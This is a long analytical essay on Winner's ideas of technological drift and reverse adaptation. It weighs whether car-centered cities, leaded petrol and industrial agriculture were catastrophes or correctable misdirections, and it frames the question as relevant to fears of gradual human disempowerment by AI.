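# Technological drift and reverse adaptation: catastrophe or costly misdirection in the historical record

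## What drift and reverse adaptation are, and what would count as catastrophe

Technological drift is change that many technologies produce together, by interacting in ways that nobody foresaw or chose and that nobody can do much to steer. In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the technical means available, which is the opposite of the usual picture, where they choose an end and then look for the means. Both ideas come from the American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a study of why people in industrial societies so often feel that they have lost control of their machines.

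When societies let technology develop in this way, did they suffer disasters they could not undo, or make expensive mistakes that they later corrected, at least in part? The answer matters to people who study artificial intelligence. One fear about AI, called gradual disempowerment, is that humans will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without anyone deciding that they should.

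### Drift

An old quarrel lies behind the term, between determinists, who think technology drives social change, and voluntarists, who think people choose it. Winner thought neither side could explain a case like that of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland whom the anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied. In the 1960s the herders knowingly chose to replace their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles, but they did not choose the changes that followed. Snowmobiles let them gather the reindeer in a single fast roundup, so they stopped staying close to the animals in winter, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because stampedes strained pregnant females. Families who could not afford a snowmobile and its upkeep sold their stock and left herding, and a highly egalitarian society developed a hierarchy within a few years.

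Drift occurs when inventors and firms across an industrial country develop each technology for a narrow purpose, and each technology changes the conditions in which the others work. People still control individual devices, but nobody controls their combined effect. Winner takes up the economist Robert Heilbroner's idea that this problem belongs to a particular period, in which technology is changing fast and the agencies that might guide it are still rudimentary.

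He says, almost in passing, that there are hardly any means of control "except in cases of extreme danger or disaster". If extreme danger does lead to control, drift should produce many moderate harms and relatively few enormous ones. But if control arrives only after the disaster, the exception offers much less protection.

In the standard American theory of democracy, people notice a threat to their interests, organise, and bargain. Winner worried that under drift they often notice too late. His examples are pollution and the loss of privacy to information technology. He adds that some effects come quickly and some are irreversible, so a group that forms afterwards can ask for little more than compensation. The useful measure here is the correction lag, the time between the first credible warning and a correction, meaning any deliberate change that reduces the harm, such as a ban, a redesign,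 a tax or a replacement.

Much of what drift brings was foreseeable. City noise rose for years before it endangered health, and anyone could have measured it and set a limit. Winner argues that people seldom build precautions into the original plan because they have learned to count on technology doing more than they intended. They hope for pleasant surprises and accept the unpleasant ones in exchange. He calls this a voluntary determinism, in which people agree in advance to follow wherever the accumulated surprises lead and call it progress.

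### The technological imperative

Drift concerns a technology's effects on its surroundings, while the technological imperative concerns what the technology needs from them. Whoever adopts a technology must also supply everything it requires to work, or as Winner puts it, "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". For example, a car is useless without fuel, repair shops and highways. Similarly, there was no shortage of donor hearts until surgeons could transplant them.

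Someone who wants a result and has chosen a means to it must also provide whatever that means requires, and whatever those requirements need in turn. The historian David Landes, whom Winner quotes at length, traced such a chain through the industrial revolution. Textile machines needed steam engines and coal, the engines and machines needed iron, iron needed more coal, and moving all of it needed railways and steamships, which needed iron and coal again. Once people depend on the result for their daily lives, these practical requirements take on moral force as well. In a country that runs on electricity, someone who objects to the next power station looks foolish or malicious.

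Winner admits that this is not unique to technology, since having a child also commits the parents to a long series of things they did not individually choose. He thinks technology is distinctive because people rarely know the full list when they take up a technology, so even a carefully considered choice can commit them to things they did not foresee.

The imperative is easy to confuse with lock-in, a state in which past investment, habits and interests make a technology hard to leave even when better options exist. The imperative applies from the start, while lock-in develops over time. A new car needs a road on its first day, when its owner could still easily return to the train. Returning becomes much harder after fifty years of building roads and houses that people can reach only by road. Obeying the imperative, in this case by building the roads, is one way a society gets locked in.

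### Reverse adaptation

Winner defines reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His first examples come from ordinary life, where people apply speed and efficiency, sensible standards for an assembly line, to reading or leisure. In a more telling example, American colleges relied on entrance examinations that a computer could mark, and computers of the 1970s could mark only pencilled squares. Schools were beginning to shape education to fit a test that was supposed to measure it. Teachers warned the testing organisation that if its basic examination did not require writing, schools would stop valuing writing.

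With large technical systems the argument has more steps. A power grid or an aircraft industry joins a great many parts, each of which depends on others. Its managers cannot tolerate surprises from anything they depend on, so they try to bring suppliers, customers and laws within their control. They plan years ahead. At that point an independent public, free to change its mind about what it wants, is one more source of uncertainty, and the managers have every reason to shape those wants too. Winner writes of "the system" as if it acted by itself, but he explains that he means a large organisation with people in it, thinking and deciding. He describes five things they may do:

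- They control their markets. Drawing on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who took his cases from companies such as General Motors and U.S. Steel, Winner describes firms that buy up their suppliers, so that they no longer have to bargain over price.
- They control the bodies that regulate them. Winner's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which in his account regularly let food companies put untested and possibly unsafe additives into processed foods.
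- They look for a new mission when the old one runs out. After NASA had landed men on the moon, its officials proposed a space shuttle, expeditions to the planets and colonies on asteroids. Under every proposal Winner hears the same plea, that the team must not break up.
- They propagate the needs they serve. Advertisers persuade people that they must have an automatic garage door opener. Winner will not call such a need false, since the person who feels it really does feel it. He says only that it did not begin with that person.
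- They find a crisis. When Congress tires of buying weapons, he writes, the Department of Defense can always produce fresh intelligence of a "gap" in exactly the area where it wants to build.

Some managers combined these. In the 1970s, electricity companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of power while warning the public of an energy crisis.

This is thin evidence. The cases are mostly American, from a couple of decades, and Winner picked them because they fit. He says that the patterns are not universal and that organisations sometimes do serve the ends people set for them. He suggests measuring how common the patterns are by working out what share of the US federal budget or of consumer spending reflects them, but says that such a test is not his present purpose. So the five patterns are a good list of things to look for in a case history, but they don't show how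 often those things occur.

### What Winner says about disaster

Directly after the five patterns, Winner writes that he is not arguing that there is "anything inherently wrong with this". He objects that people assume society controls how its tools are used, when often it does not. An end that managers have shaped to suit their equipment might still be a decent one. The definition of reverse adaptation does not imply a bad outcome, let alone mass death.

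Elsewhere in the book, however, he argues that modern technology is in a basic sense "badly made" and destructive of much that is good in nature and in human life. But the damage he means there is an ongoing loss of freedom and purpose in daily life. Near the end he grants that technology has on the whole served mankind well, and mentions health, mobility and material comfort.

The sudden disasters in the book usually come from a system stopping. Winner borrows the medical term "apraxia", the inability to make coordinated movements, to describe the breakdown of a whole network when one important link fails. He cites the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast and the energy crisis that followed the 1973 Middle East war. In his account, refusing to let a vital system grow can also do harm, from poor service to social chaos. This makes reform difficult, because everyone can picture the blackout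 and so has a reason to keep supplying whatever the grid needs, including the parts that do slow damage.

Winner's darker last chapter retells Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as the story of a man who makes something powerful, abandons it, and takes responsibility only after a disaster, when the consequences are irreversible. Winner thinks it likely that a whole culture now has Victor Frankenstein's problem. But he also says Victor was wrong to think his invention perfect, and wrong later to think that nothing could be done about it. This leaves open whether drift will end in catastrophe, and Winner's theory can't settle the question because it includes no estimate of how often that happens.

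Doug Hill, writing on the blog Cyborgology, adds several related processes to drift and the technological imperative, and concludes that their combined motion is irreversible. One of these processes is the historian Thomas Hughes's idea that people become attached to the systems they work with. Hill's example is Japan, where campaigners hoped that the reactor shutdowns after the 2011 tsunami would become permanent, but the economics minister called the idea unrealistic. Hill grants that people could in theory give up the systems they depend on, but he says the disruption would be more than they could bear. This describes very strong lock-in, and he would need evidence to show that it is irreversible.

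### Gross and net harm

Winner observes that when people talk about the "unintended consequences" of technology, they almost always mean bad ones. Unexpected benefits also occur, but they go by other names because nobody needs to do anything about them. This matters when weighing a technology's harms against its benefits, because a list of unintended consequences is a list of harms, however much the technology has helped people.

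Adding up such a catalogue gives gross harm, and subtracting the benefits from that gives net harm. A National Academy of Sciences report that Winner quotes considered net harm and declared that the benefits of technology vastly outweigh all its injuries. Winner calls statements like that a "ritual oath" that critics of technology must swear before anyone will listen to them, though his own remark about mankind being well served comes close to one.

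Winner (1986) made a better argument against the net view nine years later, in *The Whale and the Reactor*, by comparing the words "hazard" and "risk". A deep open pit beside the path that children take to school is a hazard, and people fill it in or fence it. A risk is something a person may decide to take in the hope of gain, as an investor or a gambler does. Calling air pollution a risk concedes, before the discussion starts, that it comes with some benefit and that the people breathing it get a share. Winner thought this habit of speech favoured whatever industry was already doing, because it put the burden of proof on those who wanted change.

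He is right that a net figure can hide who is harmed. But judged by a gross figure, nearly every technology looks bad, since any technology that hundreds of millions of people use will hurt many of them. Gross harm shows how much damage there was to prevent, while net harm shows whether people would have been better off without the technology. Calculating net harm also requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had one thing been different. The choice of alternative can decide the result. A polluting power station may be far better than no electricity at all but much worse than a cleaner station that costs slightly more.

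### Four tests of outcome and a test of cause

"Catastrophe" means little until the speaker says which test an outcome has to pass. Four are useful for judging a technology's record.

Scale is the most familiar criterion for catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited a volume on global catastrophic risks, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) reports in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*. This threshold counts harms without subtracting benefits. It also applies to events, and a slow harm may not count as one. Cars have killed far more than 10 million people, but a few at a time over more than a century. The threshold also would not capture much of what troubled Winner, such as the Skolts' loss of a way of life, where the count of deaths and dollars would be close to zero.

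The speed of a harm matters because it sets how long people have to react, but slow harm often gives a less clear warning. Winner recalls two cases of sudden harm whose causes were plain once someone looked. In the mid-nineteenth century, passenger trains collided head-on on single-track lines in New England, which led state legislatures to pass safety rules. Later, several British Comets, early jet airliners, fell from the sky. Investigators traced the cause to a weakness in the aluminium body, and the manufacturer redesigned the plane. The slower harm at Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State, was harder to establish. A geneticist who examined residents for the Environmental Protection Agency found signs of chromosome damage that the chemicals might explain, but he had no contemporary control group and told readers to interpret the results with caution.

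Reversibility means whether people can undo the damage itself, for example by cleaning a river, restoring a herd or bringing a price back down. Deaths are always irreversible, so a strict version of this test would make every fatal accident a catastrophe. It is more useful to ask whether a whole population, ecosystem or institution can recover.

The last of the four tests is whether society kept the ability to correct the technology. A society can keep that ability after irreversible harm, or lose it while the harm is still reversible. The Comet crashes killed passengers, but aircraft makers could still change their designs, and they did. In contrast, a polluted river might recover within ten years if the dumping stopped, but the polluter may have come to control every office that could stop it. Winner's theory bears more directly on this test than on the other three. He gives several reasons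 to expect that the regulators, markets and public wants through which people might correct a technology will adapt to its needs, but no reason to expect any particular number of deaths.

Costly misdirection is large harm or waste from a path nobody chose. It differs from catastrophe because society can still change course afterward. Winner would object to this distinction, because he suspected that much regulation only puts a more elegant administrative front on rules that already suit the industry. His warning is fair, so passing a law counts as a correction only if the harm falls. If it does, the correction counts even if the industry survives and prospers, which is a lower standard than Winner wanted.

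An outcome can pass any of these tests without having been caused by drift, so we also need a test of cause. Baum groups catastrophic risks by whether they come from nature, unintended consequences or hostile acts. Drift belongs under unintended consequences, but so do plain accidents, and the two are hard to separate. Winner imagines a supertanker breaking up on the shoals. The wreck is an accident, but decades of change that nobody chose as a whole led to a badly built ship of that size sailing that route under those laws.

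Informed choice is harder still to rule out. Winner acknowledges that a Marxist would see reverse adaptation as the ruling class getting its way and making it look like necessity. He answers that whoever held power, whatever their class, would have to take approximately the same steps. Even readers who doubt this can use it to test a case, by asking whether different people in charge, with the same information and the same equipment to maintain, would probably have done the same. If so, drift or reverse adaptation is a good explanation of the harm. If the harm depended on someone hiding a laboratory result or taking a bribe, as officials in Japan and the Netherlands did from the aircraft maker Lockheed, deliberate choice is the better explanation, though most real cases will involve both.

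An invented case shows how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose a country lays a cheap new kind of water pipe whose lining releases a poison. Over forty years the poison kills 12 million people, about 300,000 a year. Most of them are old, and most die of diseases that also have other causes. A doctor publishes good evidence in the twelfth year. By then the water companies have come to define safe water as water that passes a test, but the test was designed around the pipe and does not measure the poison. In the fortieth year the government bans the lining, crews replace the pipes, and the deaths stop.

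The 12 million deaths exceed the threshold by 2 million, so this is a catastrophe by scale. It is not one by speed, because no single year would have stood out. The damage to the water is reversible, but the deaths are not. Overall, the case counts as a costly misdirection because the country kept its ability to correct the mistake and used it after a lag of 28 years. The cause looks like reverse adaptation, unless the manufacturer knew about the harm. The net death toll is also uncertain. If the cheap pipe brought clean water to towns that would otherwise have lost 20 million people to cholera, it saved 8 million lives on balance. If ordinary iron pipe would have done the same for a little more money, the cheap pipe caused 12 million deaths and its only benefit was the money saved.

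A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a chosen group of past cases, called the reference class. Including the water pipe would raise the base rate of catastrophe if we judge catastrophe by deaths, but lower it if we judge by whether society could still change course.

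## The car-centered city

In 1900, American city streets were public places, shared by wagons, streetcars, pedlars, children at play and people crossing wherever they liked. By 1930 most city dwellers had accepted, some of them grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars. Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) traces how this happened. It is a good test of Winner's idea of reverse adaptation because the people involved argued openly about what a street was for.

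### How cars took over the street

Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were under 16, according to 99% Invisible's radio documentary *The Modern Moloch*.

Most people blamed the drivers. Juries nearly always sided with the pedestrian, and safety parades had floats on which cars appeared as demons. The obvious remedy was to slow the cars down. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour, but the police could hardly enforce limits that low. Some people therefore called for governors, devices that stop a car from going above a set speed. Two out of three police chiefs in one survey wanted them. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions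 for a local law requiring governors set at 25 miles per hour.

The proposal threatened the whole car business, since speed was one of the main reasons to buy a car. The local motor trade paid for a big campaign against it, and voters defeated it by seven to one. In Norton's account, the scare convinced carmakers, dealers and motor clubs, who together called themselves "motordom", that they had to change people's idea of what a street was for. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had been urging this since 1920, when he wanted to persuade city people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon".

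Laws alone had not worked. Pedestrians ignored painted crossings, most judges opposed restricting pedestrians, and in Kansas City some women hit policemen with their parasols. Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. Motor clubs and local safety councils spread the term and extended it to anyone who crossed away from a corner. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling offenders what they had done wrong. At a New York safety parade, a clown played a jaywalker while a slow-moving Model T bumped into him repeatedly.

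Motordom also tried to influence newspaper coverage of accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave papers blank forms for reporting accidents and sent back statistics on who was to blame. George Graham, who had proposed the scheme, announced before any forms came back that they would show pedestrians at fault in most cases. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed a new fashion for blaming jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents.

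Los Angeles turned the new attitude into law. A commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, to draft a traffic code, which took effect in January 1925. Pedestrians downtown had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. Where there was no signal, they had the right to stop traffic by raising a hand, but they didn't use it because they didn't believe drivers would stop. At first the police mostly whistled at offenders and let onlookers laugh. Cities across the country copied the code.

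### Zoning, parking and motorways

Norton argues that people had to see streets as roads for cars before engineers could rebuild the city for driving. The rebuilding took decades. After the Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, American cities used it to keep houses away from shops and workplaces, which made ordinary trips longer. Columbus, Ohio, began requiring parking spaces at new apartment buildings in 1923, and most cities adopted similar rules after the Second World War. These rules raise rents even for tenants who don't drive, and they push buildings further apart, which gives later tenants more reason to buy a car. From 1956 the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of interstate highways, while cities that preferred trams had no comparable source of money. Planners ran many of these highways straight through city neighbourhoods.

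Most of this follows from the technological imperative, since cars need roads and parking. Reverse adaptation came in through the standards officials used to judge their own success. From 1965, American traffic engineers graded roads from A to F by how freely vehicles moved. A street where people liked to shop and children could cross safely might get an F, and the engineers would then propose to widen it. Engineers who had first treated cars as a way for people to reach places ended up designing those places to keep cars moving.

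Families adapted as well. *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a review of the damage that cars do worldwide, reports that about 48 percent of American children walked or cycled to school in the 1970s, but fewer than 11 percent did in 2017. It quotes a parent from another study: "There is too much traffic for Alex to walk to school, so we drive." Driving is a sensible choice for that parent, but it adds another car to the traffic.

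### How much of it was demand

Other historians think Americans got what they wanted. John Rae wrote of their "love affair" with the car, and Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that the public chose cars over mass transit. Clay McShane and Mark Foster gave more weight to city planners, some of whom hoped to rebuild downtown around the car well before most residents owned one.

There is good evidence that people wanted cars. Cars were faster than horses and went where streetcars didn't, and millions of people bought them before anyone had built a motorway. The seven-to-one margin in Cincinnati is too large for advertising alone to explain. Even the man who ran the local automobile club's campaign in Los Angeles admitted that pedestrian control was easy to sell to a "motor-minded" population.

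Wanting a car is different from wanting a city in which everyone needs one. A car buyer in 1920, much like the Skolt herder buying a snowmobile, chose the machine without choosing what followed. Once the shops had moved to the edge of town, buying a car was no longer evidence that someone preferred driving to a short walk. So demand explains the early spread of cars well, but the later dependence on them much less well. Reverse adaptation better explains the change in what people thought a street was for, although a well-funded lobby was pushing them to adapt.

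### Counting the dead

Miner and colleagues estimate that cars have killed 60 to 80 million people since their invention. For 2019 they count about 1.67 million deaths, or 1 in every 34 deaths in the world. They built these figures by adding up three causes:

| Cause | Deaths in 2019 | Deaths since the car's invention |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic crashes | 1.30 million | 54–69 million |
| Air pollution from traffic | 0.25 million | 6.3–9 million |
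| Lead from vehicles | 0.12 million | 0.9–5.7 million |

The crash deaths include people killed by motorcycles, buses and lorries, so the toll is for motor traffic in general, not just private cars. A city with hardly any private cars would still need lorries to stock its shops. Miner and colleagues took crash deaths from direct counts, but had to estimate how many deaths from pollution and lead to attribute to vehicles. They consider the total conservative because it leaves out noise, lack of exercise and deliberate violence.

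They openly want the numbers to encourage "progressive social and political change", which is a reason to check them. But about four-fifths of the total comes from crashes, and the crash figures come largely from standard sources such as the World Health Organization.

The bigger limitation is that this figure measures only gross harm. Miner and colleagues mention benefits, such as access to remote towns and transport for disabled people, but they deliberately don't weigh them against the deaths. A net figure would depend on what cars are compared with. Cars may well have saved lives compared with a world that had no motor vehicles, and so no ambulances or food lorries. But they probably killed many more people than they would have if held to 25 miles per hour in cities, as the Cincinnati petitioners wanted. In 2019, 43 percent of the people killed in crashes were on foot, in a wheelchair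 or on a bicycle, and slower streets would have protected these groups most.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol did its damage less visibly. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) lists it among "widely accepted tragedies". In 1921 General Motors' laboratory found that an additive called tetraethyl lead would stop the knocking in Cadillac engines. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) recounts that GM and the chemical company DuPont named the fuel "Ethyl Gasoline" and kept the word "lead" off the label. Soon afterwards, workers at all three plants making the additive began to hallucinate, trying to brush imaginary insects off their arms. More than 300 became psychotic, and at least 13 died.

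The makers of leaded gasoline stopped selling it for a while, and in 1925 the US Surgeon General held a meeting to decide whether to ban it. Three health scientists, Yandell Henderson, David Edsall and Alice Hamilton, predicted that it would raise the amount of lead in people's bodies everywhere. Sales resumed, and their prediction proved correct.

The industry's chief expert at the meeting was Robert Kehoe, a young pathologist who later became medical director of the company that sold the additive. For the next fifty years industry paid for nearly all research on lead, and most of the money went to him. Kehoe argued that lead was a normal part of the human body, because he had found it in people who never handled the additive. But he had no unexposed comparison group, since some of these people worked in the same contaminated plant and the others were Mexican villagers who ate from dishes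 that contained lead.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist, found the mistake while working out the age of the earth. He kept finding more lead in his samples than theory allowed. He built an ultra-clean laboratory, tested ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and Greenland ice, and in 1965 published his conclusion that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Representatives of the Ethyl company offered him research money for favourable results. He refused, and then lost his contracts with the US Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1970 the National Research Council set up a study of airborne lead, made Kehoe a consultant and left Patterson out.

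Needleman took part in this fight and plainly dislikes Kehoe, but he backs up his account with letters and Senate testimony. In 1979 he and his colleagues showed that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests even when they had no symptoms, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. Until then, US health officials had worried only about children with at least 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, roughly the level at which a child becomes visibly ill. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8 percent of young American children surveyed from 1976 to 1980 had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre. US health authorities now act at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

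The first large cuts in leaded petrol came partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers began fitting in the mid-1970s to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. The technological imperative helped here, because filling stations had to supply the unleaded fuel that converters needed. The United States finished banning leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

Poorer countries took longer to phase out leaded petrol. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began its campaign against the fuel, 117 countries still used it. Algeria sold the last of it in July 2021 (UNEP, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021). Counted from the 1925 meeting, correction took about 50 years in the United States and 96 in Algeria.

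UNEP cites an estimate that the worldwide ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Miner and colleagues put all deaths from vehicle lead over the past century at no more than 5.7 million. The UNEP rate should be higher, because it describes what would happen if today's much larger fleet and population still used leaded petrol. But five years at that rate would exceed Miner and colleagues' total for the century, and a difference that large means nobody knows the death toll well.

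The damage to intelligence is somewhat better measured. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports one study's estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points. The average loss was about two and a half points per person, and it was greater for those who were children when leaded petrol use peaked.

Lead exposure fell quickly once leaded petrol was phased out. In Shanghai, 57.8 percent of children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1997, when the city began the phase-out. The share fell to 25.7 percent a year later and 5.8 percent by 2006, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. But the harm is permanent for people already exposed. The skeleton stores lead, and *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, which concerns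 the leaded fuel that light aircraft still burn, calls the damage "irreversible and untreatable". Old lead also remains in soil and road dust, which vehicles stir up again.

### Safer driving and slower streets

Driving has become far safer. In 1923 more than 20 Americans died for every 100 million miles vehicles travelled. By 1966, when Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars, the rate was about 5.5, and by 2014 it was about 1.1. Seat belts, stronger car bodies, better roads and better emergency medicine all helped. Much of the decline came before 1966, so federal regulation can't explain all of it.

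However, the death rate per mile understates the harm in a society that has arranged itself so that people must drive more miles. About 41,000 Americans died on the roads in 2023, more than twice as many as in 1923. Over that century, the death rate fell by well over 90 percent per mile but only about a fifth per person. Miner and colleagues note that US crash deaths began to rise again after a long decline, partly because of the popularity of SUVs. In one American study, a child hit by an SUV was eight times as likely to die as one hit by an ordinary car.

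The Netherlands did better by changing its streets. Road crashes killed more than 400 Dutch children in 1971 and more than 3,200 people of all ages in 1972. Parents blocked streets in protest under the slogan "Stop the Child Murder", and the 1973 oil crisis gave the government another reason to act. In 1976 it gave legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where cars must go at walking pace and children may play anywhere. Over the following decades, authorities built separate cycle paths and cut the speed limit on many city streets to 30 kilometres per hour. Fewer than 700 people died in 2023, nearly 80 percent below the 1972 figure, while American deaths fell by about a quarter over the same period. The Dutch did not give up their cars, and they still own more of them than Nigerians do, although Nigeria has twelve times as many people.

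A few cities have removed motorways. Portland, Oregon, closed a riverside expressway in 1974 and turned it into a park. San Francisco tore down the Embarcadero Freeway after an earthquake damaged it in 1989, and Seoul replaced an elevated road with a stream between 2003 and 2005. These removals show that a city can do without a road that once looked essential. But each involved only a few miles of road, while the American interstate network is nearly 49,000 miles long.

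### New York's congestion charge

The most closely measured recent correction is the charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. It began in January 2025 and is $9 a day for most cars. The economist William Vickrey had proposed something similar in the 1950s. Congress blocked one plan in 1977, another collapsed in 1987, and a third failed in the state Assembly in 2008. The state approved the present scheme in 2019, but the governor suspended it in June 2024, then revived it that November at a lower price.

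In the first year, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone, a fall of 11 percent, and the charge raised more than $550 million for public transport, according to MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the authority that collects the charge. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with other large American cities and found that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11 percent. The gain was 15 percent in the first four months and 10 percent after that, probably because some drivers came back when they noticed the roads were clearer. Traffic outside the zone also sped up slightly, though opponents had predicted it would get worse.

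Researchers disagree about the effect on air quality. The MTA cites a Cornell study that found 22 percent less fine-particle pollution in the zone, but Cook and colleagues found no detectable change. Their result is easier to believe, since traffic fell by only 11 percent and much of a city's fine-particle pollution comes from other sources.

Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Congestion Relief Zone Results After Year One Suggest Notable Road Safety Benefits* reports that monthly crashes in the congestion pricing zone fell from 549 to 496, while those in a comparison area fell only from 502 to 492. Most of the improvement was in crashes that hurt nobody. The researchers suspect that faster traffic made the remaining crashes more dangerous. In Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, a supporter of the congestion charge who had built a traffic model to forecast its effects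 calls the results "more humdrum" than expected.

The charge has also survived in court so far. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had acted unlawfully in trying to end it (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026, *Federal judge rules NYC's congestion pricing can continue, ending lengthy legal battle*). The government's appeal was still pending in September, according to Law360's *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*.

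The World Health Organization counted 1.19 million road deaths worldwide in 2021, only 5 percent fewer than in 2010. Deaths per vehicle fell by more than half over that period, but the number of motor vehicles more than doubled. UNEP expects 1.2 billion new vehicles in the coming decades, many of them in developing countries.

### Was it a catastrophe?

The car-centered city was a catastrophe by scale. Even the lowest estimate of crash deaths, 54 million, is more than five times the threshold of 10 million that Bostrom and Ćirković proposed, and it excludes harm from pollution, lead and carbon emissions. These are gross figures, though. The car-centered city was not a catastrophe by speed, since the deaths were so spread out over time.

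The harm is only partly reversible. Nobody can bring back the dead or restore the IQ points that people now in middle age lost to lead. But the population can recover, since children born after the phase-out grow up with far less lead in their blood. The Dutch have also shown that a street can become a place to play again. A whole suburb is harder to convert, because its buildings will stay far apart for as long as they stand.

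Societies also kept the ability to correct the technology, though they often used it very late, so by this test the car-centered city is a costly misdirection. Lock-in still makes some corrections much harder than others. Refiners could take lead out of petrol without drivers having to change how they lived. A charge of $9 a day does require some drivers to change, and it took effect about seventy years after Vickrey's proposal.

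On the test of cause, different people in charge of the streets would probably have done much the same. Any company that sold fast cars would have fought speed governors, and any engineer who judged roads by traffic flow would have widened them. But the Dutch case counts against strict inevitability, because officials there were also rebuilding cities for cars until protests led them to change course.

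Leaded petrol is a weaker example of drift. GM's engineers knew that ethanol also stopped engine knock, so they could have sold cars without poisoning anyone with lead. Keeping "lead" off the label and trying to buy Patterson's research were deliberate. Reverse adaptation helps explain why so many doctors accepted a "normal" level of lead that was only the usual level of contamination. But much of the delay in dealing with lead came from people protecting a product they had good reason to think was dangerous.

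## Industrial agriculture

Industrial agriculture is farming that depends on buying synthetic fertiliser, specially bred seed, pumps, pesticides, machines and, for livestock, feed and drugs. It is harder to judge than the car-centered city. Americans could have had cars without giving them the whole street, but nearly half of humanity eats food that farmers could not have grown without synthetic nitrogen.

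### How each part came to need the next

Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it in the form of the gas that makes up most of the air. Farmers used to supply it with manure, with crops such as beans that add nitrogen to the soil, and with limited imports of Peruvian guano and Chilean saltpetre. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to make ammonia, which plants can use, by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure, and Carl Bosch developed the process for industrial production. Haber said in his Nobel lecture that he had wanted to replace the nitrogen that harvests take out of the soil. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) adds that Haber also wanted to supply Germany with explosives.

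The rest of the chain is easiest to follow in the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat, rice and maize through poor countries from the 1960s. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder who had worked on wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, described the steps in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970). Mexican farmers used more fertiliser, and yields rose until, at about 4.5 tonnes per hectare, the plants began to fall over. Breeders then crossed in a dwarf wheat from Japan, and the highest possible yield doubled to nine tonnes. The new wheat also gave 20 to 25 kilos of extra grain for each kilo of nitrogen, up from ten. After the seed reached India, farmers there more than doubled their use of nitrogen in five years.

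Heavily fertilised wheat needs reliable water, and Indian farmers sank about 70,000 private wells in the 1969–70 season alone. Farmers also have to sow it on time. The sowing date hardly mattered under the old methods, because poor soil limited the crop anyway, but with the new methods a late start could cut a year's harvest of wheat and rice from twelve tonnes per hectare to seven. Bullocks could not thresh so much grain before the monsoon, so village workshops built hundreds of thousands of small threshing machines, and farmers waited a year or two for a tractor.

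A dense field of one variety suits pests too. Borlaug therefore included insecticides and weedkillers in his list of what governments had to make available, along with credit and a fair price for grain. He warned that even then breeders would have to keep producing resistant varieties, because diseases change.

This is an example of the technological imperative, like the chain from textile machines to coal and railways that Landes traced. But Borlaug and his colleagues foresaw many of the requirements and planned for them.

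Confined animals fit the pattern less well, since using fertiliser does not require farmers to keep pigs indoors. Cheap grain made it profitable to bring feed to animals instead of letting them graze. Once thousands of animals shared a shed, however, they did need ventilation, bought feed and drugs. Their manure piled up in places with too few fields to use it, while grain farmers elsewhere bought manufactured nitrogen fertiliser.

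### Yield as the goal

Critics such as the Indian activist Vandana Shiva argue that the Green Revolution pursued yield at the expense of good diets and small farmers. Borlaug's own account partly supports them. He said research in Mexico was "restricted to that which was relevant to increasing wheat production", and he admitted that yields of beans and lentils, which people who live on cereals need for protein, had hardly risen. The supply of these crops per person in India fell by about half between 1961 and 2000. Researchers at Rothamsted, an English station with wheat samples going back to the 1840s, found that the zinc and iron in the grain held steady until the 1960s, then fell when the station switched to short, high-yielding varieties.

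The tomato is a clearer case of reverse adaptation. Starting in 1949, an engineer and a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, developed a harvesting machine and a tomato to suit it, according to UC Davis' *UC tomato harvester designated historic landmark*. The fruit had to ripen all at once, come off the vine easily and survive rough handling. It became known as the "square tomato", and most of it went into foods high in sugar and salt. The machine was profitable only on large farms, and more than four in five of the 5,000 growers went out of business within five years. Still, UC Davis reports the view that without the harvester, the whole industry would have moved to Mexico when its Mexican guest workers went home.

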